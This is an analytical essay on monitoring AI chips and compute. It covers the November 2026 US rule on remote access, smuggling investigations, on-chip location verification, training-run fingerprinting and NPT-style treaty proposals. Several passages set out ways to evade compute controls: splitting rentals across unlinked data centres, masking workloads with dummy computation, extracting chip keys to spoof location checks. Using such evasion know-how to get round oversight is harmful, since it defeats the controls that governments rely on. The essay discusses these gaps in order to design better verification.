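Governments could count advanced AI chips about as reliably as inspectors count fuel assemblies, because each chip is a separate manufactured object. A count would show who has enough chips to train a large model but not how they use them, since the same chips can recommend films, train a medical model or look for flaws in a bank's software. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022. In November 2026 it extended its controls to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it still relies on sellers and data centres to identify their customers.

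### The case for counting chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, makes the standard case for monitoring computing power. An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms, but compute requires physical chips. A government can detect large numbers of chips, measure how much work they can do and deny them to a buyer. It also has few companies to deal with, since Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

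Large collections of chips are hard to hide. Suppose an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, costs roughly $30,000 and needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A cluster of 100,000 would then cost $3 billion and draw 140 megawatts, so its owner would need a large grid connection and a building that satellites can see.

Accounting for chips would be simpler than accounting for nuclear material. At a large reprocessing plant, measurement error alone can hide the loss of several weapons' worth of plutonium, but chips have serial numbers and can be counted individually. A registry could begin with manufacturers' sales, record each resale and remove chips when their owners scrap them.

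Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium in that training a model does not use them up, so a smuggled chip can keep working for years. A chip registry would therefore track the capacity to make models rather than the models themselves, much as the IAEA tracked Iran's centrifuges until 2021.

### What chips lack

Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and enrichment leaves particles that are very hard to remove completely. A chip that has been switched off and wiped keeps no trace of the models it ran, unless its manufacturer designed it to keep a record.

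Inspectors can also judge the likely use of uranium by measuring how far it has been enriched. No similar measurement can distinguish a harmless training run from a dangerous one, because both consist mostly of the same multiplications. An observer would need to know the data and the purpose to tell them apart.

Chips also have an ordinary commercial market, with distributors, resellers and leasing companies in many countries. A lorry can carry the servers needed to hold a few hundred chips. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts each, 750 chips draw about one megawatt, no more than many factories use.

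Remote rental of computing power has no nuclear equivalent. A customer in Hangzhou can train a model on chips in Malaysia and download the result while every chip stays where the seller delivered it, so even a perfect registry of chip locations would not detect this use.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies had been renting chips in this way for several years. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the top ten chip importers, as data centres there sold computing power to China. In May 2026 BIS confirmed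 that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), but a company that only rents computing power does not receive any chips.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It contains an end-use control, meaning that it restricts chips according to who will use them and for what. Its main provisions are:

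- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- If a data centre starts providing such a volume after it has received the chips, its owner or operator may need a licence.
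- Data centres that already did so before the rule have 90 days to obtain one.
- Suppliers have to check who a data centre's customers are, including their direct and indirect owners.
- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier files reports.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000, roughly that of an H100. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard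 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to TechCrunch. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $22 million.

Under the new control, BIS will consider each application on its merits rather than impose a ban. BIS has also allowed some sales to China itself. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets a supplier apply to sell certain chips there if the total does not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States and the buyer screens out unauthorised remote users.

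The rule includes a small peaceful-use carve-out. A data centre needs no licence for computing power that a Chinese company uses exclusively for a commercial recommender system, such as one that chooses products for an online shop. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat. But they can run on the same chips as a language model, and a customer could switch between the two with a software change. A company has to file a notice with BIS to use the exemption, but BIS would still need some way of seeing what the chips are running to check that declaration.

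Enforcement depends on what suppliers know. BIS expects an exporter to keep records of how a data-centre customer checks its own customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. This gives suppliers a good reason to ask questions but no way to detect a false answer, and a customer who hides its ownership from the data centre will also hide it from the chip seller.

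Lawyers dispute BIS's view that the 2023 wording already prohibited rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". BIS weakens its own claim by describing the rental provision as a "new control" and a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which suggests that those did not already cover rental.

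The rule also formally repealed the unenforced diffusion rule of January 2025, including its licence requirement for the weights of closed models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. (The firm also lists the United Arab Emirates among the destinations for which exporters now need a licence, with an exception for approved companies.) BIS now has general rules for the chips and for renting them, but none for the weights of models trained on them.

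### A breakout time for computing power

The breakout calculation for a uranium plant also works for a cluster of chips:

Training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of time used)

The table shows how long three jobs would take, assuming each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice because it often waits for data. The middle one, 2 × 10^25 operations, is about what the largest Chinese model had used by October 2026, according to ChinaTalk. The last is the threshold in the repealed diffusion rule, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes.

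| Training job | 750 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning run of 10^23 operations | 4 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 2 × 10^25 operations | 2.1 years | 58 days | 6 days |
| 10^26 operations | 10.6 years | 289 days | 29 days |

The new rule should catch a Chinese company that openly rents enough chips to train a leading model from scratch. With 750 chips, the company would need more than a decade to reach 10^26 operations, so it would have to rent far more than the threshold to finish while the model was still useful. A limit on capacity is also more practical than a limit on total operations, because a data centre's operator knows how many chips it is renting out before the work begins.

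Fine-tuning falls well below the threshold. The Chinese military researchers who made ChatBIT started from an open-weight model that Meta had already trained, and 750 chips would complete a large modern fine-tuning run in four days. A state that wants a military model can therefore fine-tune an existing one and skip the initial training that the rule covers.

The rule also allows customers below the threshold to run finished models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with two trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs at least 25 H100s. A customer just under the threshold could run almost 30 copies at once. For surveillance or cyberattacks, being able to run many copies of an existing model may matter more than being able to train a new one.

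Customers can also divide their work among data centres. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Ten unconnected data centres could each rent 700 chips to the same company without reaching the threshold at any of them. The company couldn't easily train one large model across all ten, because the connections needed would probably make them linked, but it could run finished models or do separate fine-tuning jobs. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves these customers.

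A more basic problem with the analogy is that the "breakout time" in the table is the time needed to reach a regulatory threshold. Regulators chose 10^26 operations as a rough marker of the most advanced models, and no dangerous ability appears at exactly that number. Nuclear breakout time is based on the amount of plutonium that a weapon requires, which does not change from year to year.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

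Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months.

If the eight-month pace continued, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.6 × 10^24 in four years, a sixty-fourth as many. The same 750 chips could then train it in two months instead of 10.6 years. They would need about a year at the slow end of the range and about five days at the fast end. These figures are not forecasts, but even the slow one would be a large change for a rule based on a fixed number.

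To keep the original level of protection against that model, BIS would have to lower the threshold from 750 chips to about 12. Many small companies and university laboratories have that many. Their suppliers would have to apply for licences or prove that no covered customer was involved, and officials would have far more applications to read. At some point the rule would cover so many ordinary users that officials could not enforce it.

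How seriously algorithmic progress weakens a 750-chip limit depends on the limit's purpose. If Washington mainly wants Chinese companies to stay behind the best American models, the limit may even become stricter over time, because leading developers also benefit from better algorithms and the hardware gap grows as they build larger clusters. If it wants to prevent anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability, the limit loses its effect as algorithms improve. The BIS text mentions both aims, referring to the training of "advanced" models and to uses such as weapons development and cyber-espionage.

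Faster chips are less of a problem for a threshold set in TPP, because TPP measures performance. If the next chip is twice as fast, 12 million TPP covers 375 chips instead of 750. A threshold set in operations is easier to evade. A chip can perform roughly twice as many eight-bit operations as sixteen-bit ones with the same TPP score, so developers who train with less precise arithmetic reach 10^26 operations sooner on the same hardware.

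### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one of the indictments, in which three people were accused in March of conspiring to divert US-assembled servers to China. In a more recent case, officials accused a Californian man of smuggling chips worth more than $300 million. At $30,000 each, that would be about 10,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under ten months.

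Charges are only allegations, and they are a poor guide to the total because nobody knows how many shipments investigators missed. But even the alleged amounts are large compared with a threshold of 750 chips.

The most contested case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments' joint statement of 17 November announced no charges (Department of Justice, 2026).

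Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites an October 2025 claim that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. It also cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia's listing. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission. Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, relaying Deutsche Welle, reports that an internal Nvidia review in December 2025 found no evidence of diversion. Singaporean police are investigating separately.

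Megaspeed faces two separate accusations. The first is that it sent chips to China, which would be smuggling. The second is that it kept the chips in South-East Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, which may have been lawful at the time. Alibaba is reportedly its largest customer. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* quotes a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell, who cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres and accused the department of leaving this route open.

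Inspectors with a list of serial numbers could test the first accusation by checking whether the chips were in the data centres. This check would not detect the second, because all the chips would be there. More than a year after the June 2025 visit, the authorities had not said publicly whether any chips were missing. A seller's records and one visit are weak substitutes for a registry with repeated checks.

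Some host governments are starting to collect better information. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. If Malaysia compares the two figures, it could notice a site that imported 10,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 2,000.

### Can a chip report its own location?

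Location verification would let a chip's maker or a government check roughly where the chip is without a visit. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server.

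A reply that reaches a server in Singapore in less than 13 milliseconds is enough to rule out China, because the nearest part of the country is about 2,000 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem more distant by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the chip's key and give it to a device near the server, or leave another chip there to answer. An offline chip gives no answer, which is suspicious but may have an innocent explanation.

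The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require makers of advanced chips to build in some form of location verification before export. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed the bill in March, calling the mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible and warning that they could damage trust in American chips. The association's members would bear the costs, so the objection is partly self-interested. The technical complaint is only partly convincing, because measuring signal delay to estimate a chip's location is simple. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate which country its chips were in. Nobody has shown publicly that the method still works after an owner has had months to tamper with the hardware, which is the case that matters for smuggling.

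Location verification would not detect remote rental, because a chip in Malaysia rented by a company in Hangzhou would correctly report its location as Malaysia. A separate bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, addresses that problem. The House of Representatives passed it in January by an overwhelming majority, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). To issue its November rule, BIS treated rental as an end use of exported chips.

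### Methods compared

The table lists five ways of monitoring chips in order of how soon governments could use them. Each reveals information that a company or state might want to keep from a rival.

| Method | Readiness | Shows where chips are | Shows what they do | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Could start now from sales records | Only where owners declare them | No | The size and growth of a country's AI capacity |
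| Site inspection | In use, with the host's consent | Yes, at sites that inspectors know about | Very little | Layout, equipment and perhaps customers |
| Power monitoring | Available for large sites | Only large sites | Scale and timing of the work | When a developer is training a major model |
| On-chip location reporting | Exists, but unproven against tampering | Yes, approximately | No | Exact or approximate sites, which could become targets |
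| Workload classification | Crude versions now, reliable ones still in research | No | Partly | Methods, data or the model itself |

The first four methods support each other. Inspectors can use a registry to learn what to look for and location checks to help choose where to go, while power use may reveal a site that nobody declared. Governments could begin with the monthly reports that the November rule requires for American-owned sites in the five added countries. National Law Review notes that the reports must include the product, quantity, destination and TPP, which is most of what a registry needs.

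The secrecy problem is worst for military sites. Iran argues that attackers could use inspectors' information to choose targets, and a government could make the same argument about a data centre that runs its air defences. That government might accept a count of chips at civil sites but refuse to let a foreign manufacturer locate every chip it owns.

Workload classification is the only method that directly addresses what the chips are used for. A data centre operator can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the chips exchange data. In a large training run, thousands of chips usually work in step for weeks, while a finished model runs on small groups of chips whose load follows demand. These differences may be enough to distinguish training from everyday use, but they won't reliably distinguish a recommendation system from a language model, or a civil language model from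 a military one. A customer can also disguise the pattern by adding pointless work.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model, proposes a more rigorous way to check training. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, a short code that cannot be used to reconstruct the model. The owner would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would later take fingerprints from a random sample of chips, ask the owner to identify the run behind each one, and repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that they produced the recorded weights.

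Inspectors could check a small sample of the chips. If a secret run used 5,000 chips out of 100,000, checking 45 at random would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. For the same chance of detecting a run on only 750 chips, inspectors would need to check about 306, which is manageable for a large data centre. Nuclear inspectors use the same arithmetic for containers in a store.

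It is harder to repeat the training without exposing the model's weights and data. Inspectors need these for the stretch they repeat, so both sides would have to trust the computer used to repeat it and the people who run that computer. Researchers also have to show that an owner cannot invent a plausible record for a run that never happened. The method can establish that a run took place as described, including its size and the data used, but a person would still have to judge whether the resulting model was meant for peaceful use.

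Shavit's method also covers only the chips on the list, the same weakness that inspectors discovered in Iraq. He therefore wants governments to monitor the chip supply too, so that nobody can assemble a large untracked cluster. That is much easier for future chips than for those already sold, and American sales records will not cover chips that China designs and makes.

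## Could an international agreement on the NPT model govern AI?

Under an agreement on the NPT model, states could use AI for peaceful purposes, and inspectors would check that they used it for nothing else. Such an agreement would be much harder to operate than the NPT, because inspectors would have more trouble telling military AI from civil AI and would learn more secrets in the process. A narrower agreement, under which states declare their largest training runs, is more realistic, although it would mainly provide early warning.

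### When agreements on dual-use technology work

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from artillery to cyber weapons, to find out why states managed to limit some and not others. They rate each technology on two scales:

- Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civil use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civil version.
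- Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civil economy use the technology.

The harder it is to tell military technology from civilian technology, the more closely inspectors have to look. Battleships had heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lacked, so the naval powers of the 1920s could limit them by treaty and rely on their own intelligence services to check compliance. An enrichment plant looks much the same whether its purpose is civil or military, so inspectors have to go inside.

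The more deeply a technology is integrated into a country's army and economy, the more inspectors would learn about both. Inspectors at an enrichment plant learn about a country's nuclear industry and almost nothing about its tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but the only secrets they mentioned were nuclear ones. Inspecting a technology that the whole army and economy depend on would expose far more.

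If a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, only intrusive inspection can detect cheating, and states refuse intrusive inspection. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way to prove it was not one.

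| Technology | Telling military from civil use | Military integration | Civil integration | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hard | Low | Low | NPT, with inspections |
| Chemical | Hard | Low | High | Chemical Weapons Convention, with inspections |
| Biological, since 1953 | Hard | Low | High | Biological Weapons Convention, without inspections |
| AI | Hard | High | High | None of this kind |

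The ratings for AI are a forecast. AI was not one of the 24 technologies, because it improves other weapons and is not usually a weapon itself. The same two scholars developed the forecast in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND. They expect AI to make some weapons harder to recognise. A crewless warship, for example, needs no living quarters, so it may look like a crewless cargo ship.

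A technology's ratings can change over time. Spacecraft entered the dead zone only in the 1970s, as they became more versatile and more widely used. Long-range missiles, which were never in it, became easier to tell from civil rockets. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets were still on open pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, which made it easier to agree on limits. Both sides had built silos so that their missiles would survive an attack, not to help the other side count them.

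### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines the weapons it bans by their purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This definition also covers chemicals invented since the convention was written.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals by purpose, which gives inspectors little idea of where to look, so it also has three lists, called schedules. The first contains warfare agents and their immediate precursors, which have few peaceful uses. The second contains chemicals that have some commercial uses but that a state could divert to weapons, and the third contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. A permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspects plants, and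 the rules are strictest for the first list.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans weapons by purpose, but it has no such lists and no verification body. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a large weapons programme that other governments struggled to detect. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the United States accepted such a weak treaty partly because it saw little military value in biological weapons and assumed Moscow would have little reason to cheat. An attempt to add inspections collapsed in the early 2000s.

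Chemicals and biology have the same ratings in the table but very different treaties, so the two scales alone cannot explain the outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to the industries. By the 1990s chemical companies were already heavily regulated and had relatively few secrets that inspectors could reveal, and governments persuaded them to accept inspections. Biotechnology companies had valuable new research to protect, and they opposed inspections.

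Concern about industrial secrets explains the failure of the later talks better than it explains the lack of inspections in the original Biological Weapons Convention. Modern genetic engineering began in 1973, a year after the convention, so biotechnology companies had few such secrets to protect when it was negotiated. The Soviet Union's refusal to admit inspectors is a simpler explanation. Political opposition can therefore block an agreement before industrial secrets become an obstacle.

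AI companies today resemble the biotechnology companies more than the chemical ones, since their methods change quickly and are very valuable to competitors. A treaty that banned only harmful purposes would be easy to write but would have the weakness that the Soviet Union exploited. Lists would help inspectors more, though a list of dangerous models would soon be out of date. A list of chips and large data centres would last longer because they are physical and expensive to replace.

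### What the main proposals would check and offer

The best-known proposal is an IAEA for AI, which OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023. Versions differ, but most would have an international agency set safety standards, check that developers follow them, do technical research and help countries use AI safely.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, member states under its proposal would regulate the most advanced models at home, share the benefits of AI broadly, and restrict non-members' access to chips and other essential inputs. The last commitment would give states a reason to join, and would also give members control over countries that never agreed to the rules.

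The "NPT+" of Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) would allow a limited spread of advanced AI, with rules on how states may use it and a system for sharing its benefits. It would depend less on invasive monitoring than an IAEA for AI would. That should make it easier to negotiate, but members would have less evidence that others were following the rules on use.

The strictest proposal is a global compute regime. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model above an agreed amount of computing power. It has three parts:

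- Technical controls would build limits into the chips, for example a cap on how many operations they can perform without a new licence.
- Tracking would follow chips from the factory to their users through a registry and checks on buyers.
- Legal controls would restrict exports and perhaps limit how many advanced chips manufacturers may produce.

They compare the regime to taxation. Employers withhold income tax before they pay wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. In the same way, a chip could block a forbidden training run in advance, and inspectors could study the records later. They admit that parts of the system, especially the changes to chips, are not ready.

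| Proposal | What somebody would have to verify | What members would get |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA for AI | That developers meet safety standards | Help with safe use and shared research |
| Chips for Peace | That members regulate advanced models and do not supply outsiders | Shared benefits and access to chips |
| NPT+ | That states with advanced AI follow rules on its use | Limited access to advanced AI and shared benefits |
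| Compute Pause Button | That no training run exceeds the limit | Protection from models that nobody can control |

The Compute Pause Button avoids one of the two problems in the dead zone, the need to tell civil from military use. Inspectors have to make that distinction only if a treaty permits one use and forbids the other. A limit on all training runs above a certain size applies whatever the model is for, just as the NPT bans nuclear explosives for any purpose. Inspectors would still learn secrets, and the limit would do nothing about the misuse of existing models.

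Civil demand for large models is enormous, whereas there was hardly any for nuclear explosives. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 operations, a figure from regulatory proposals, as an example of an initial ceiling. The largest Chinese model had already used about twice that by October 2026. A ban at that level would rule out new models the same size as some that companies already sell.

In their chapter, Vaynman and Volpe reject a universal treaty in favour of an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Members might put it on separate hardware and isolated networks, or add a technical watermark that civil models lack. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. The plan would be difficult to carry out because armed forces currently gain a lot from buying ordinary commercial models, as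 the Pentagon did with Claude. A state that wanted to hide a military system could also leave out the watermark, so the cartel would need a way to find unmarked military systems.

### What the nuclear analogy is used for

Many people who use the nuclear analogy do not want to copy the NPT. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them by the problem they address: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. She finds that the analogy serves three functions that do not depend on the two technologies being very similar.

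One use of the nuclear comparison is to supply concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In their version, a state hesitates to seek dominance through superintelligent AI because rivals could sabotage its data centres.

Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated the wartime bomb programme despite its extreme secrecy. He concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the belief that a long, secret lead will give them time for it later. Nuclear history also makes it harder to dismiss international ownership of computing power as absurd, since governments seriously discussed a similar plan for atomic energy in 1946.

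Hatz is right that a comparison can be useful because it fails. But her review is weaker evidence that the analogy is generally useful, because she included only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. Scholars who thought the comparison was a waste of time were unlikely to write such works.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to an IAEA for AI is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Nuclear inspectors visit a small number of specialised sites, but AI inspectors might need a model's algorithms, its training data and details of how its owner used it to establish what it was for. If a government used related models for air defence, intelligence and tax collection, an inspection of one could reveal weaknesses in the others. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, conclude that the harm to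 security from such openness would always outweigh the benefits of restraint.

Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control offers a partial reply. As Hatz summarises it, Baker thinks verifying an AI agreement could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, if the agreement concentrates on chips and governments prepare the technical methods early. This argument holds fairly well for training a large model, which takes thousands of chips and several weeks, but not for fine-tuning or running one, which is how most military users would get what they want. Vaynman and Volpe's "always" is therefore too strong, but they are right about any treaty that tries to control uses.

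Critics also point out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. A treaty binds states, and a company may move its work or have interests that differ from its government's. This objection is weaker, because inspectors already visit private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and governments can impose treaty duties through national law. The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can act against a company on its own territory, although the people who modify open-weight models are much harder to reach.

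A third objection is that no natural threshold marks the point at which an AI model becomes dangerous. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, needs a roughly fixed amount of material, and it is hard to dispute that a state has exploded one. Any fixed limit on computing power also weakens as algorithms improve.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly. Whenever a model reached a given score on broad tests with less computing power than any earlier model had needed, the panel could lower the limit, with a safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They cite the EU's AI Act as a precedent, since the European Commission can update its thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. This is a sensible way to keep the limit current, but states would be signing a treaty without knowing what it would forbid in five years, and each revision would help some countries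 and hurt others.

The objection about unequal status starts with the NPT's two classes of members. An AI treaty would also create two classes if it let today's leaders, mainly two countries, keep their most advanced models and stopped everyone else from having them. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to preserve American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and wanted to stop others from getting them. They doubt that the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean. No event has convinced nearly everyone of the danger of AI as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

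A state would expect much more in return for giving up advanced AI than for giving up nuclear weapons. Supporters of the NPT model can point out that almost every state joined the treaty despite its inequality, because most did not want a bomb and did want their neighbours to go without one. But those states could still have nuclear electricity, whereas a state that gave up advanced AI would lose something it wanted for its hospitals and factories as well as its army.

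### What could a treaty offer when models are free?

The NPT offered help with peaceful nuclear energy when few countries could build a reactor alone. Access to ordinary models would add little to an AI treaty's appeal, because anyone can download good ones without promising anything. Since the best open models are only months behind the closed ones, privileged access to a closed model would also be a small benefit, except perhaps in cyber defence. Models have also become much cheaper to use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a more than 280-fold fall between November 2022 and October 2024 in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

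Computing power would be a more attractive benefit because it is scarce and unevenly distributed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered chips used for AI. It also reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent, leaving roughly a tenth for all other countries.

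The value of computing power as a treaty benefit depends on the amount offered. By the rough figures used earlier, 25 H100 chips, costing about $750,000, could run an open model with two trillion parameters for a ministry's staff. A treaty could provide this cheaply, but many governments could afford it on their own. A cluster of 10,000 chips would cost about $300 million and would be a real incentive to join. It could also perform 10^26 operations in under ten months, so the treaty would give states that accept its limits the capacity to exceed them. Article IV has the same defect when a state asks for an enrichment plant.

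Lending computing power would be safer than giving it away. The supplier could host the chips, let members train medical or language models on them, and cut off a member that broke the rules. Like fuel leasing, though, it would suit only states content to depend on a supplier. Others may prefer a weaker open model that nobody can take away.

A treaty could make access to models more valuable by restricting open release, but the treaty itself would have created that scarcity, and poorer countries would have reason to see this as a loss. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards informal channels and suppliers that regulators cannot see. It proposes keeping models widely available and putting safeguards into the chips that run them, overseen by a body with some of the IAEA's functions. That is a better offer to poorer countries, but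 it depends on safeguards that are still largely unproven, and old chips without them would remain in use for years.

Some other benefits would remain valuable even if every model were free. A treaty body could warn members about software flaws before attackers learned of them, train their regulators, or test models in languages that the big developers neglect. None of these would do much to help a member train a dangerous model, and the body could withhold its early warnings from states that broke the rules.

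### An agreement to give warning

Existing official rules for AI mostly come from traditions other than arms control. Hatz notes that the EU's AI Act draws on product safety law, and that the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, draw on ideas about responsible innovation. Neither gives one state the right to inspect another's data centres. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have meanwhile been writing separate export rules.

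*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an August article for War on the Rocks, describes a modest agreement between those two countries. Both would promise to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Each country could continue developing AI but would get some warning of what the other was about to achieve.

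Daley assumes, but does not claim, that both governments want such a bargain. A country that expects to fall behind would welcome the warning, but one that expects a lasting advantage from being first would not. The agreement is therefore most plausible while neither side is confident that a lead would last.

Even two willing governments could get trapped in a cycle. If one fears espionage and restricts what inspectors may see, the other becomes less certain that the first is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use the uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of espionage. AI can make the cycle worse, because a system that is better at spotting a hidden training run is also better at inferring secrets from harmless records. For example, an analyst might work out from a series of reports on chip use how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its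 equipment is.

The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 show how a dispute over inspections can end. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Washington wanted seven. Underground tests needed inspections because instruments could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. No measurement could show that seven visits were enough and three were not, so each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

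For AI, Daley wants monitoring that reveals only what the parties agreed to check and lets the inspected country verify what information has left its territory. He calls this "filterability" and concedes that nobody has shown it to work against a determined state. Inspectors would also need the records while training was still under way, since a government can copy a finished model before anyone responds. The agreement would need regular revision because developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing power when they run it, without retraining it.

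Technical work can begin before the politics are settled. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and governments later used the results in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That is far too long for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests, which the two countries could first run separately or through unofficial groups. They could use models that contain no secrets and measure how much cheating the methods catch and how much private information they leak.
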